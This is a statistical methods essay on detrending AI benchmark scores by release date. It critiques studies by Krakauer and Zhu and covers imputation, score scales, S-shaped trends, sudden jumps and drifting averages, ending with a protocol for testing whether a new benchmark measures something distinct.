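Imputation can also build in the structure that an analyst is looking for. The method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos adjusts for the average level of each model and benchmark, then describes the remainder with two dimensions. When they hid known scores, the method recovered them with a median error of 4.6 points. That is useful for prediction, but counting components in a table completed this way is partly circular. All 133 benchmarks had weights of the same sign on the first component of the completed table. As a check, they correlated the reported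 scores alone with that component, and 131 benchmarks still correlated positively. This is reassuring, although the component itself came from the completed table.

Tests on hidden scores can only use scores that somebody chose to publish. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) notes that naturally missing entries provide no ground truth. Accuracy on published scores is therefore weak evidence about how a 2021 model would do on a 2026 benchmark.

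For studies of release date, the safest starting point is usually to choose a deliberately small set of benchmarks and analyse only the models with scores on all of them. Imputation and pairwise correlations are more useful for checking whether those models are unusual.

### Sources and scales of the scores

An evaluation harness is the software that gives a benchmark's tasks to a model and grades the answers. Zhu's study uses a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model through a single harness. Tables compiled from developers' announcements cover more benchmarks, but the prompts, effort settings and graders differ. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores can vary by 1 to 3 points between identical runs and by more than 5 points between harnesses. They accepted these differences because a single controlled setting would have left too few scores.

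Random differences of this kind weaken correlations, but differences that affect all of a model's scores strengthen them. For example, if one developer reports every result at maximum effort and another uses default settings, the first developer's models will look better on every benchmark than other models released around the same time.

The source of a score can also depend on the age of the benchmark. In Zhu's price data, developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten older benchmarks that tie the capability scale together, but only 19% of the scores on the others. The data include 357 combinations of model and benchmark with more than one published score, and comparing these duplicates is a direct way to estimate how much the source matters. Using a single harness does not correct for test questions that have leaked into the training data. Zhu could test nine of the ten older benchmarks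 for this and found that six behaved differently for models from different release years, even after allowing for ceilings. Leakage is one possible explanation, and it would add to the shared trend by making newer models look better on several benchmarks at once.

Even accurate scores do little to distinguish models when most are near the top or bottom of the scale. Krakauer treats a benchmark as saturated once the best models pass 90%, and suggests tracking the standard deviation of scores among models released around the same time, which shrinks towards zero as the benchmark saturates. In the price study, Zhu applied a similar rule, keeping an older benchmark as a link only if the scores of models released after 1 July 2024 had a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. Very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, most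 models in Zhu's leaderboard data score close to zero and a few score much higher, so those few largely determine its Pearson correlations.

A common remedy is the logit transform, which replaces a score p, as a proportion, with

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit transform stretches both ends of the scale. An increase from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 on the logit scale, while an increase from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. The stretching also magnifies noise. On a test with 200 questions, a score of 98% has a standard error of about one point, so the increase from 98% to 99% could easily be luck. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit, so the analyst has to move them slightly inwards. The transform also makes no sense for unbounded scores, such as the Elo ratings that some benchmarks calculate from head-to-head comparisons.

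Ranks avoid these problems and can handle any relation that rises steadily, which is why Epoch AI used them. But when models are nearly tied, their ranks mostly reflect noise.

When Zhu extracted three factors from the leaderboard data, the first factor's share was 74.5% with the original scores, 91.8% with logits and 94.5% with ranks. Zhu concluded that the first factor's dominance was not an artefact of the original scale, which seems right. But changing the scale alone moved the share by 20 points, so shares from studies that use different scales are not comparable. For the same reason, comparing a raw-score share before detrending with a rank-based share afterwards would be meaningless.

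### The release date

A developer may announce a model and publish its scores long before releasing it. OpenAI published scores for o3 in December 2024 and released the model in April 2025. Developers also update models without renaming them, so outside testers may score a later version, or snapshot, than the one first released.

For most analyses, the best date is the public release date of the snapshot that produced the scores. If a table pairs a later snapshot's scores with the original release date, the model will seem unusually strong for its date on every benchmark that used the later snapshot, which produces a residual correlation between those benchmarks. When all the scores come from an announcement, the announcement date is a reasonable choice, as long as the analyst treats every model the same way.

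The date a database first lists a model is a poor substitute for its release date, partly because a change in data collection can make older models look newly released. In Zhu's price data, 141 of 496 models first have a price in August 2026, the month Zhu switched from archived web pages to live data, which included listings the archive had missed. Zhu used the actual release dates to distinguish new models from newly observed ones.

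Small errors in release dates matter more when the sample covers a short period. If release dates fall evenly over two years, their variance is 24²/12 = 48 months squared. Random errors with a standard deviation of one month add 1 to this, so a regression on the recorded dates removes 48/49, or 98%, of the variance due to a linear trend. Over six months, the variance of the true dates is only 3, so with the same errors the regression removes only three quarters of the variance due to the trend.

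The training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end, is useful for checking whether the model could have seen a benchmark's questions or learned about a recent event. But developers can build a new reasoning model on an old base, so models released many months apart can have nearly the same cutoff. Detrending by cutoff would leave the progress between those releases in the residuals, where it could be mistaken for a general ability among models released around the same time.

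### What to report

An analysis of benchmark correlations should state:

- the number of models and their earliest and latest release dates, separately for each pair of benchmarks if the pairs use different models
- whether a row is a base model or a configuration, how the analyst chose between duplicates, and how the result changes without each model family
- the share of missing scores by benchmark and by release year, and how the analysis handles them
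- who ran each evaluation, and with which harness and effort setting
- the scale of the scores, the benchmarks near their ceiling or floor, and the main result on at least one other scale
- the definition of release date and its precision
- each benchmark's correlation with release date, calculated from the same models as the correlations between benchmarks

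## Regressing each benchmark on release date

Once the score matrix and the release dates are ready, detrending takes six steps:

1. For each benchmark, fit the line score = a + b × date by least squares.
2. Subtract the line from the scores. What is left, the residual, is the number of points by which a model beats or misses the score expected for its release date.
3. Divide each column of residuals by its standard deviation.
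4. Correlate every pair of columns to get the residual correlations.
5. Find the components of the new correlation matrix, and note the first-component share and the sign of each benchmark's weight.
6. Run parallel analysis on the residuals.

Step 3 gives the benchmarks equal weight. In Krakauer's data, release date explains 72% of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores and 47% in GSM8K scores. If both columns start with a variance of 1, their residuals have variances of 0.28 and 0.53, so without step 3 GSM8K would have almost twice the weight of GPQA Diamond.

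In step 6, the analyst should also regress the random columns on the real release dates. Regression makes the benchmark residuals uncorrelated with date, and the random data should share that property. Skipping this regression makes only a tiny difference with a straight line and 19 models, but the difference grows with more flexible trends.

For the five invented models from the first section, the fitted lines rise by 9 points per half-year in maths and coding and by 7.5 points in science. The residuals are:

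| Model | Maths | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | 5 |
| B | 4 | −1 | −7.5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| D | −4 | −9 | 2.5 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Model E has the highest score on all three tests, but is only 2 points above the trend in maths and coding, and exactly on it in science. Removing the trend lowers the first-component share from 90% to 68%. This share is not good evidence of a strong general factor, because the weight for science now has the opposite sign to the other two, so the component contrasts science with maths and coding. With so few models, pure noise would also often give a share this large.

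### Why detrending equals controlling for date

An analyst could instead use the original scores and add release date as a second predictor, for example by predicting coding scores from maths scores and date. Economists once disagreed about which approach was better. Bradford Smith warned in 1925 that removing trends first could hide the true relationship between two series, and he preferred to include time as a variable. Frisch and Waugh (1933), in *Partial Time Regressions as Compared with Individual Trends*, proved that both approaches give the same coefficient.

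Their numerical example has seven observations of two variables, x and y. x rises by 1.46 per period and y falls by 2.14. Regressing y on x alone gives a slope of −1.24. Detrending both variables first gives a slope of +0.48, as does regressing y on x and time. Detrending also changes the correlation between x and y from −0.87 to 0.50. The two methods give the same slope because a regression on x and time estimates the effect of x only from the part of x that time does not predict, which is the residual from the trend.

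Steps 1 to 4 therefore produce ordinary partial correlations between benchmarks. Any statistics package can calculate these directly, which is a quick way to check the code. The equivalence also holds if the trend has several terms, such as date and date squared, as long as every benchmark gets the same terms.

The two methods do give different values of R². In Frisch and Waugh's example, x and time together explain 96% of the variance in y, while detrended x explains only 25% of the variance in detrended y. They pointed out that the gap reflects only the strength of the trend in y. Someone who predicts coding scores from maths scores and release date will get a high R² even if the maths scores contribute very little.

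Frisch and Waugh also warned that neither method can recover a long-run relationship that follows a straight line. Suppose the price of sugar falls steadily for years and people buy more sugar as a result. Detrending the data or adding time as a variable removes this effect along with any unrelated growth in consumption. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when exposure changes slowly. *Alternative adjustment for seasonality and long-term time-trend in time-series analysis* notes that detrending can remove part of a real long-term effect and so bias the estimate towards zero.

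If a single ability had improved steadily and raised every benchmark score, detrending would remove that improvement too. Zhu points out that adjusting for date removes real progress along with everything else that changes with newer models. A low residual correlation therefore does not show that the scores rose for separate reasons, though a high one is evidence of a common factor among models released around the same time.

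### Krakauer's detrended results

Of Krakauer's 39 models, 19 have scores on all five benchmarks in the main battery: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of competition problems. The fitted trends range from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH. Release date explains the least variance in GSM8K and the most in GPQA Diamond.

Krakauer repeated the analysis without GPQA Diamond, which allowed 22 models.

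| | Five benchmarks, 19 models | Four benchmarks, 22 models |
|---|---|---|
| First-component share, raw | 90% | 93% |
| First-component share, detrended | 77% | 81% |
| Mean residual correlation | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Positive residual correlations | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 |

Parallel analysis kept the first component of the detrended scores in both batteries, and Krakauer reports that it rejected the second component in the five-benchmark battery. Krakauer concludes that the positive manifold is not an artefact of time.

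The paper compares the mean residual correlation of 0.71 with a raw mean of 0.82, but these figures come from different batteries. The 0.82 is the average for Krakauer's eight-benchmark battery, which includes older tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The 0.71 is for the five-benchmark battery, whose first component has nearly equal weights and an eigenvalue of 4.50. The formula for equally correlated benchmarks gives that battery a raw mean of (4.50 − 1) / 4 = 0.87, so detrending lowered the mean correlation by about 0.16, not 0.11. The same calculation for the four-benchmark battery gives a raw mean of 0.91 and also a fall of 0.16.

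The 13-point fall in the first component's share, from 90% to 77%, also understates how much of the general factor tracked release date. The earlier formula linking the shares before and after detrending implies that date explains about 57% of the variance in an average benchmark, which is consistent with Krakauer's range of 47% to 72%. The 77% is a share of the remaining 43%, so it represents about 33% of the original variance. The original 90% therefore consists of roughly 57 points that follow the straight-line trend and 33 points of shared variation around it.

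Krakauer describes the detrended 77% as comparable to Ilić and Gignac's 66%. These percentages are different kinds of share, so the average correlations are a fairer comparison. They are even closer, at 0.71 in Krakauer's detrended data and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data. Some of this agreement may be luck, because many of Ilić and Gignac's tests were similar to each other.

The residual correlations vary widely. GSM8K and HumanEval correlate at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86. Krakauer interprets the first pair as an execution group and the second as a reasoning group. MMLU correlates with each of the other benchmarks at between 0.76 and 0.79. The lowest correlation, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, is 0.47. The overall mean is 0.71, which implies that the remaining three correlations average about 0.59. With only 19 models, these estimates are imprecise. The usual 95% interval for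 the correlation of 0.47 runs from about 0 to 0.77, and it assumes that the models are independent, which models from the same developer are not.

### What a straight line misses

Scores have a floor and a ceiling, so progress on a benchmark often follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow while almost every model fails, fast in the middle, and slow again near 100%. A straight line cannot fit this curve, so part of the trend stays in the residuals.

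Suppose that the average score on two invented benchmarks follows the logistic curve

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−1.5t))

at seven equally spaced dates, from t = −3 to t = 3. Many models come out at each date, and their scores differ from the curve only by noise that is independent on the two benchmarks. The true correlation among models of the same date is zero.

| t | Curve | Best straight line | Difference |
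|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.1 | −7.6 | 8.7 |
| −2 | 4.7 | 11.6 | −6.8 |
| −1 | 18.2 | 30.8 | −12.5 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 95.3 | 88.4 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 107.6 | −8.7 |

The line captures 95% of the curve's variance, but the differences in the last column still have a variance of 80, and they are the same on both benchmarks. If the noise has a standard deviation of 9 points, its variance is 81, so the residuals correlate at 80 / (80 + 81) = 0.50. With five benchmarks of this kind, the first component would explain 60% of the variance after detrending, as it would if their residuals had a genuine correlation of 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points, the false correlation is only 80 / (80 + 400) = 0.17.

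The smaller figure is probably a better guide to Krakauer's data, in which release date explains at most 72% of the variance in any benchmark. In the example, the straight line explains 75% of the total variance when the noise is 20 points and 90% when it is 9 points.

Fitting a straight line can also create *negative* correlations between residuals if one benchmark approaches its ceiling early and the other starts to rise late. Moving one of the curves two time units earlier and the other two units later puts mid-period scores above the fitted line on the early benchmark and below it on the late one. The residuals then correlate at −0.66 with 9 points of noise and at −0.31 with 20 points, although scores on the two benchmarks are again unrelated among models of the same date.

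This might explain part of the grouping in Krakauer's residual correlations. Models neared the ceiling on GSM8K and HumanEval well before they did on MATH and GPQA Diamond. Curvature would therefore tend to raise the correlations within each of these pairs and lower the correlations between the pairs, which is the pattern Krakauer attributes to execution and reasoning. Repeating the analysis with curved trends would help separate the two explanations.

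Curvature is unlikely to explain the whole mean of 0.71, however, because a better-fitting trend would have to account for about 71% of the variance that the straight line left unexplained. Date would then explain around 87% of the variance in an average benchmark instead of 57%. An error that large should be obvious in a plot of scores against date. When Zhu related scores on the leading factor of a 2026 leaderboard to release date, a straight line explained 47.7% of the variance and a logistic curve 50.5%, so the curve accounted for only about 5% of what the line had missed. Individual benchmarks may curve more, since those that rise early and those that rise late can offset each other in a factor score. Zhu did not repeat the detrending with logistic curves.

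### Choosing a more flexible trend

An analyst can fit a curve instead of a line, but each extra parameter uses up information, and 19 models do not provide much.

| Trend | Fitted numbers per benchmark | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | Misses curvature |
| Quadratic | 3 | The oldest and newest models largely determine the bend |
| Logistic, floor and ceiling fixed | 2 | Depends on choosing the right floor and ceiling |
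| Logistic, floor and ceiling estimated | 4 | Often cannot tell where the ceiling is |
| Spline with 5 degrees of freedom | 6 | Can follow clusters of strong or weak models |
| Separate average for each of 4 periods | 4 | Ignores progress within a period |

Krakauer's growth curves show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling. Krakauer fitted straight lines, logistic curves and Gompertz curves (a lopsided S-shape) to the best score so far on each benchmark, and chose between them with AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The selected curve for HumanEval levels off at 104%, an impossible score. For GPQA Diamond, the logistic curve has a much lower (better) AIC than the line, 16.7 against 29.6, but both were fitted to only eight points. The standard small-sample correction, with the noise variance counted as a parameter, adds 30 to the logistic curve's AIC and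 only 6 to the line's, which reverses the choice. Krakauer's curves also describe the best score so far, whereas detrending needs the average score at each date.

Fixing the ends of the logistic curve avoids much of this trouble. A sensible floor is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options per question, and the ceiling can be 100% unless the answer key has known errors. The curve then has two parameters, a midpoint and a steepness, the same number as a line. With a floor of zero, an analyst can get nearly the same result by fitting a straight line to the logit-transformed scores. Because each benchmark has its own curve, correlating residuals on the original scale is no longer exactly equivalent to partial correlation.

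A spline joins short polynomial pieces into one smooth curve, and its degrees of freedom control how much it can bend. Environmental epidemiologists have used splines for decades to separate the effects of pollution or weather from long-term trends, but their results can depend on the smoothing settings. In *Time series smoother for effect detection*, You, Lin and Young (2018) obtained both significant positive and significant negative correlations from the same dataset by changing only those settings. *Acute Effects of Ambient Particulate Matter on Mortality* describes a reanalysis of air pollution studies that found no single method was best and recommended checking how much results depended on the choice.

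Fitting too flexible a trend reduces precision and introduces bias. For a residual correlation of 0.71 among 19 models, the 95% interval is 0.36 to 0.88 after a straight-line fit and 0.29 to 0.90 after a spline with five degrees of freedom. The threshold in parallel analysis also rises. Bias arises because, if several strong models happen to be released in the same two months, a flexible curve will rise to fit them and absorb their shared advantage into the trend.

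Period dummies are variables that give each period its own average. They make no assumption about the shape of the trend from one period to the next, but they don't remove the trend within each period. If release dates are spread evenly and scores rise in a straight line, then with m equal periods, 1/m² of the variance due to the trend remains, which is a quarter with two periods and about 6% with four. Adding a slope shared by all periods removes this remainder but requires one more parameter.

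With a sample as small as Krakauer's, it seems best to report both the straight line and the fixed logistic curve, with a quadratic or a few period dummies as a check. If the average residual correlation stays near 0.7 under all of these, the shape of the trend matters little. If it ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, the data cannot support a single corrected figure.

### Sudden jumps

Some changes in AI are too abrupt for a smooth curve to fit. OpenAI's first reasoning models, in September 2024, scored much higher than earlier models on several kinds of test at once. Suppose that two benchmarks have nothing in common except a 40-point jump halfway through the period, and that each also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. A straight line captures three quarters of the variance due to the jump. The remaining quarter has a variance of 100, the same as the noise, so the residuals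 correlate at 0.50. A spline fits better, but it turns the jump into a slope, so the benchmarks still share errors for models released just before and just after the jump.

When the date of a jump is known in advance, an analyst can add an indicator variable that is 0 before the date and 1 afterwards. *Clarifying life lost due to cold and heat* did this for annual death counts, in which a boundary change had caused steps in the 1960s. It combined indicators for the steps with a spline that had only one degree of freedom per decade. It matters that the evidence for the steps came from outside the data, because an analyst who searches the residuals for a convenient break will nearly always find one.

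Reasoning models are harder to handle than a boundary change because developers kept releasing other models after September 2024. From then on, two models released on the same date could differ greatly on many benchmarks because only one was a reasoning model, and no function of date can remove that difference. An indicator for reasoning models would remove it, but the analysis would then test whether benchmarks correlate among models of the same date *and* type. The advantage of reasoning models may be part of the general ability under study, so an analyst should report the results with and without the indicator.

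### Drifting averages

Detrending assumes that scores scatter around a stable trend. Average scores may instead drift, because developers build on earlier work and an unexpected gain in one year carries over to the next year's models. The simplest model of drift is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous value plus a random step.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of independent random walks with 50 values each and regressed one on the other. A standard test at the 5% level should find a relationship in about 5% of such pairs, but it found one in roughly three quarters. The test treats the 50 values as independent evidence, but neighbouring values in a random walk are nearly the same, so two unrelated series can easily drift in the same or opposite directions for most of the sample.

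Subtracting a straight line does not solve this problem. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that a detrended random walk appears to move in cycles, typically with a period of 0.83 times the sample length. Fitting the line creates these cycles, and they lengthen with the series. Their *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (1983) found that time "explains" about 44% of the variance in a random walk with no trend, and that pairs of detrended random walks correlate spuriously. Date explains a similar 47% of the variance in Krakauer's GSM8K scores. Scores have plainly risen, but an R² of that size does not show that the trend is a straight line.

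Adding more models from the same years would not help much, because their scores would scatter around the same drifting averages. The signs of the correlations are some evidence against independent drifts, which produce false correlations of either sign. Five independent drifts would rarely make all ten correlations positive, as they are in Krakauer's battery, but a drift common to all five benchmarks easily could.

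Granger and Newbold advised economists to analyse changes as well as levels and to compare the results. In their simulations, the test on changes showed a false relationship between two random walks in 8% of cases, compared with 76% for levels. They also cited a regression of British consumption on spending and the money supply, where the adjusted R² was 0.99 for levels and −0.03 for changes.

The equivalent for benchmarks is to sort the models by release date and subtract each model's scores from the next model's scores. The correlation between these changes shows whether a model that gains more than usual on one benchmark also gains more than usual on another. If models scatter independently around a slowly moving average, the drift has little effect on this correlation, and its expected value is the same as that of the correlation among models released at the same time.

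In the five-model table, the changes in maths and coding correlate at 0.41, those in maths and science at −0.85, and those in coding and science at 0. The straight-line fit gave residual correlations of 0.46, −0.85 and −0.19, so the two methods largely agree. Real release dates are unevenly spaced, and a longer gap allows more progress on every benchmark, so the analyst should regress the changes on the length of the gap before correlating them. Ordinary significance tests will also be wrong, because neighbouring changes share a model's score.

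### Plots to check

Most failures of detrending are easier to see in a plot than in a correlation matrix. The most useful plots are:

- **Scores against release date, with the fitted trend.** Draw one panel per benchmark and mark the reasoning models. Look for S-shapes, jumps, predictions above 100%, and old models that determine the slope on their own.
- **Residuals against release date.** An arch or a wave means that the trend has the wrong shape. If several benchmarks show the same wave, their residual correlations are too high; if the waves are opposite, the correlations are too low.
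- **Each residual against the previous one in date order.** A rising pattern is a sign of drift. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures the same thing: it is near 2 if neighbouring residuals are unrelated and near 0 if they are almost equal. It averaged 0.32 in Granger and Newbold's regressions of one random walk on another.
- **Residuals on one benchmark against residuals on another, coloured by date.** The slope of this plot is Frisch and Waugh's coefficient. If the early models form one cluster and the late models another, date is still contributing to the correlation.
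- **The size of the residuals against release date.** Residuals shrink as models approach a ceiling, so a few older models can dominate the correlations even after detrending.
- **The mean residual correlation and first-component share under each trend.** Include the straight line, the fixed logistic curve, the quadratic and the period dummies, with confidence intervals from resampling whole model families and refitting the trend each time.

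## A pre-specified test on 96 frontier model configurations

Krakauer had only 19 models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu applied the same correction to a larger, newer dataset and wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. Zhu mainly wanted to know whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure anything beyond general capability, but first had to find out how much of the general factor was a release-date trend.

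### The data and the plan

The scores come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Zhu kept 421 of its 548 configurations and used twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test economically useful work. In GDPval, judges compare pairs of answers to professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests work at a computer's command line, τ²-Bench tests tool use in conversation with a simulated user, and τ³-Banking tests multi-step banking work. The other eight cover science, general knowledge, coding, long documents and instruction following. The main results use the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

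Zhu set out four hypotheses:

- One factor dominates the battery.
- That factor follows release date with an R² of at least 0.30, and detrending lowers its share of common variance by at least 15 points.
- The economic benchmarks form a factor of their own.
- Several factors predict economic scores better than a single average does.

Zhu saved the plan at 14:18 UTC, captured the leaderboard page 59 minutes later, and produced the first result six minutes after that. These times come from file records in Zhu's own working environment, which Zhu concedes are weaker evidence than a registry's timestamp. The plan was deposited publicly only later. The leaderboard was also public before the plan existed, so its general pattern could have influenced the thresholds. The plan is still useful because readers can see where Zhu departed from it. The most important departure is that Zhu's main analysis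 uses one row per configuration instead of the planned one row per base model.

### Release date and the first factor

All twelve benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first factor's scores followed release date with an R² of 0.505 for a logistic curve and 0.477 for a straight line, well above the 0.30 that Zhu had required. A cluster analysis of 409 configurations, including many with incomplete scores, similarly split them into a weaker group with a median release date of September 2025 and a stronger group with a median of March 2026.

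Zhu then regressed every benchmark on release date, refitted the factor model to the residuals, and repeated the analysis on two smaller samples.

| Sample | Variables removed | Drop in first-factor share |
|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | Release date | 14.9 points (74.5% to 59.6%) |
| 89 base models | Release date | 24.1 points (90.2% to 66.1%) |
| 58 models with known training compute | Release date | 16.5 points |
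| The same 58 models | Release date and compute | 9.3 points |

The drop of 14.9 points is what we would expect if release date accounted for about half of the first factor, in line with the R² of around 0.5. Zhu describes the main result as the removal of about a fifth of the factor, since 14.9 is a fifth of 74.5, but this understates the trend because detrending shrinks the total common variance as well as the first factor. Before detrending, the three factors in Zhu's model carried 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 units of variance, or 10.45 in all. If release date accounted for half of the first factor and none of the other two, detrending would leave the first factor with 3.90 units out of 6.56, a share of 59%, which is almost exactly what Zhu found.

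### Why the share needs three factors

Parallel analysis kept only one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against a random-data threshold of 1.79, while the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. In a one-factor model, that factor carries 100% of the common variance by definition, both before and after detrending, so measuring a change in its share requires at least two factors. Zhu used three, which the plan had declared in advance as an exploratory step beyond what parallel analysis supports. The data do not single out three as the right number, and the BIC, which penalizes extra factors more heavily than the AIC, was best with four.

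The share also depends on the position of the axes, which an analyst can rotate within the space that the factors span without changing the model's fit. Zhu estimated the model by maximum likelihood, which gives extra weight to benchmarks with little unique variance, so the first axis need not capture the largest part of the common variance.

In Zhu's data, the first factor almost certainly wasn't chosen to capture as much variance as possible. The second factor has a variance of 2.34, but no component of the correlation matrix after the first has a variance above 0.91. If the same three factors were rotated so that the first captured as much as possible, the other two could have at most about 0.91 each. The first would then have at least 8.63 of the three factors' 10.45 units of variance, or about 83% or more instead of 74.5%.

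CritPt, a physics benchmark on which most models score near zero, may explain the odd axes. It has a loading of 0.99 on one factor of the detrended solution, so that factor is almost entirely CritPt. Converting scores to ranks or logits reduces the influence of CritPt's few high scores. Both conversions gave much higher raw shares (94.5% and 91.8%), which suggests that 74.5% is unusually low for this battery.

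### How uncertain the drop is

The usual way to compute an interval for a detrending effect is the bootstrap. The analyst draws 96 configurations at random from the 96, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits the date regressions and both factor models to this sample and records the drop in the share. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the drops form the interval. Both shares have to come from the same resample because an unusual draw affects them together.

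Zhu estimates a drop of 14.9 points, with an interval from −5.3 to +32.7. The estimate is 0.1 points below the 15-point threshold, but the interval is too wide for that shortfall to matter. The data are compatible with a drop twice as large as the threshold, no drop, or a small rise. Zhu's study therefore doesn't establish at the 95% level that detrending reduces the first factor's share, although the estimate is in that direction.

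Despite this interval, one can be fairly confident that the first factor rises with release date. For 96 independent configurations, a straight-line R² of 0.477 would have a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.61. One can be much less confident about how far the trend inflates the first factor's dominance over the other factors. Some of the extra uncertainty probably arises because the axes can settle in different positions in different resamples. Zhu notes that the leading direction of the maximum-likelihood solution is weakly determined in these data.

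Adding more models would narrow the interval only slowly. If its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, an interval of plus or minus 5 points would take about 1,400 configurations with complete scores. Zhu's interval may also understate the uncertainty, because resampling single rows treats two settings of one model, or two models from one developer, as independent.

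Zhu discloses that the 15-point threshold was based on a mistake. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance in one model of benchmark scores and 41% in another. When writing the plan, Zhu attributed the difference to adjusting for model size. But the second analysis also used logit scores, and logit scores without any adjustment for size gave 41% too. Zhu was right to keep the threshold after discovering the mistake, since changing it after seeing the result would have been worse, but there is no longer any particular reason to treat 15 points as the mark of a large effect.

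### One row per model

When Zhu kept only the row with the highest overall index for each base model, 89 rows had complete scores. In these rows, the share before detrending rose to 90.2%, and the drop after detrending grew to 24.1 points.

Effort settings may plausibly explain the larger drop. Suppose a model scores 30 at low effort and 50 at high effort. Both rows have the same release date, so a date trend can't explain the 20-point gap, and it stays in the residuals. If extra effort helps on most benchmarks, such gaps keep the general factor strong after detrending. Keeping one row per model removes these gaps, so more of the remaining variation follows the date. To explain the higher share *before* detrending, we must also assume that effort helps much more on some benchmarks than on others, which would add variance outside the general factor when all settings are included.

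This probably does not explain the whole change, because the 89 rows are all among the original 96 configurations, so the two analyses differ by only seven rows. The drop also seems too large. If detrending removed variance only from the first factor, a fall from 90.2% to 66.1% would require release date to account for 79% of that factor, compared with about half in the main analysis. Removing seven of 96 rows is unlikely to strengthen the trend that much. A change in the position of the axes seems at least as likely an explanation.

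The formal result nevertheless depends on the unit of analysis. The drop easily exceeds the 15-point threshold with base models, the unit the plan specified, but falls just short with configurations. Zhu calls the configuration-level analysis the conservative choice, which is fair for this hypothesis, but a result that depends on seven rows is weak evidence either way.

An analyst who repeats the study could avoid most of these difficulties by also reporting the average residual correlation and the first-component share, since neither depends on the number of factors or the choice of axes. Zhu's first component captured 79.4% of the total variance before detrending. If it follows release date about as closely as the first factor does, the earlier formula gives a share of about 67% after detrending. That fall of 12 or 13 percentage points would be similar to the fall from 90% to 77% in Krakauer's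 battery.

The results for training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) are even less certain. Among the 58 models with known compute, removing date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, but removing date and compute together lowered it by 9.3. This can happen if removing a second variable takes variance from the smaller factors as well as from the first. Zhu concludes that removing compute as well as date does not strengthen the correction. But if the main interval extends about 19 points to either side with 96 rows, it would extend about 24 with 58, so a difference of 7 points could easily be chance.

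### A two-step protocol for new benchmarks

People who build a new benchmark usually want to show that it measures something the existing ones miss. Because the shared trend makes raw correlations a poor guide to this, Zhu proposes two steps that need only scores and release dates:

1. **Structure.** Regress every benchmark, including the new one, on release date. Fit a factor model to the residuals, allow the factors to correlate, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
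2. **Prediction.** Set the new benchmark aside and predict its scores from the other benchmarks, first from their plain average and then from several factors. Compare the errors on models left out of the fitting, and check whether a bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero.

By Zhu's rule, a benchmark that passes both steps adds a new construct, and one that fails both only measures the progress trend again.

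The four economic benchmarks failed the first step, because parallel analysis supported only one factor for the whole battery. In the exploratory three-factor solution, all four loaded most strongly on the same factor after detrending, with loadings from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) But Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82) and a test of broad knowledge (0.69) also loaded on that factor, so it looks more like a factor for agentic work, with some knowledge mixed in, than a specifically economic one.

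For the second step, Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The factors were re-estimated each time using only those four groups. The table gives the best result for each set of predictors, averaged over the four economic benchmarks. Ridge regression and the elastic net are linear methods that shrink their coefficients to reduce overfitting.

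| Predictors | Best method | R² on left-out models |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | Random forest | 0.459 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | Ridge regression | 0.771 |
| First factor only | Elastic net | 0.110 |
| Three factors | Ridge regression | 0.808 |
| Three factors, release date and scale | Ridge regression | 0.800 |

Predicting with three factors instead of the average lowered the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. On scores with a variance of 1, the error fell from about 0.225 to 0.188, or by about a sixth. The gain was positive on all four economic benchmarks, although the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The overall gain was 0.038 with one row per base model, and ranged from 0.021 with two factors to 0.059 with five, so it is much more stable than the drop in the first-factor share. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks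 better than an average did, so the gain isn't specific to economic work.

The R² of 0.110 for the first factor alone is surprisingly low for a factor with three quarters of the common variance, given how well a plain average predicts. Zhu infers that the economic signal lies in the secondary factors, but the low R² more likely results from how Zhu calculated the factor scores for this step. When factors are correlated, the formula in effect removes from each score most of what it has in common with the others. A model's general level then shows up only in the three scores taken together, so the "first factor" in the table is not the dominant factor of the structural analysis.

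This may also explain why the gain reversed under other prediction methods. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the three factors did worse than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks. The squared error rose by 0.23 with random forests and 0.18 with gradient boosting. A decision tree splits the models at a cut-off on one predictor at a time. A linear method can recover the general level by adding the three scores, but a tree has to approximate that sum with many cuts, learned from only about 77 models. An analyst could test this explanation by giving the trees both the plain average and the factor scores. The linear methods also predicted better overall, so their results deserve more weight.

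### Why the two steps can disagree

Parallel analysis rejects any dimension that is too small to distinguish from chance. A dimension can be real and help predict a few benchmarks while accounting for little of the variance in the whole battery. The second component in Zhu's data has an eigenvalue of 0.91, or 8% of the total variance, so it could modestly improve prediction.

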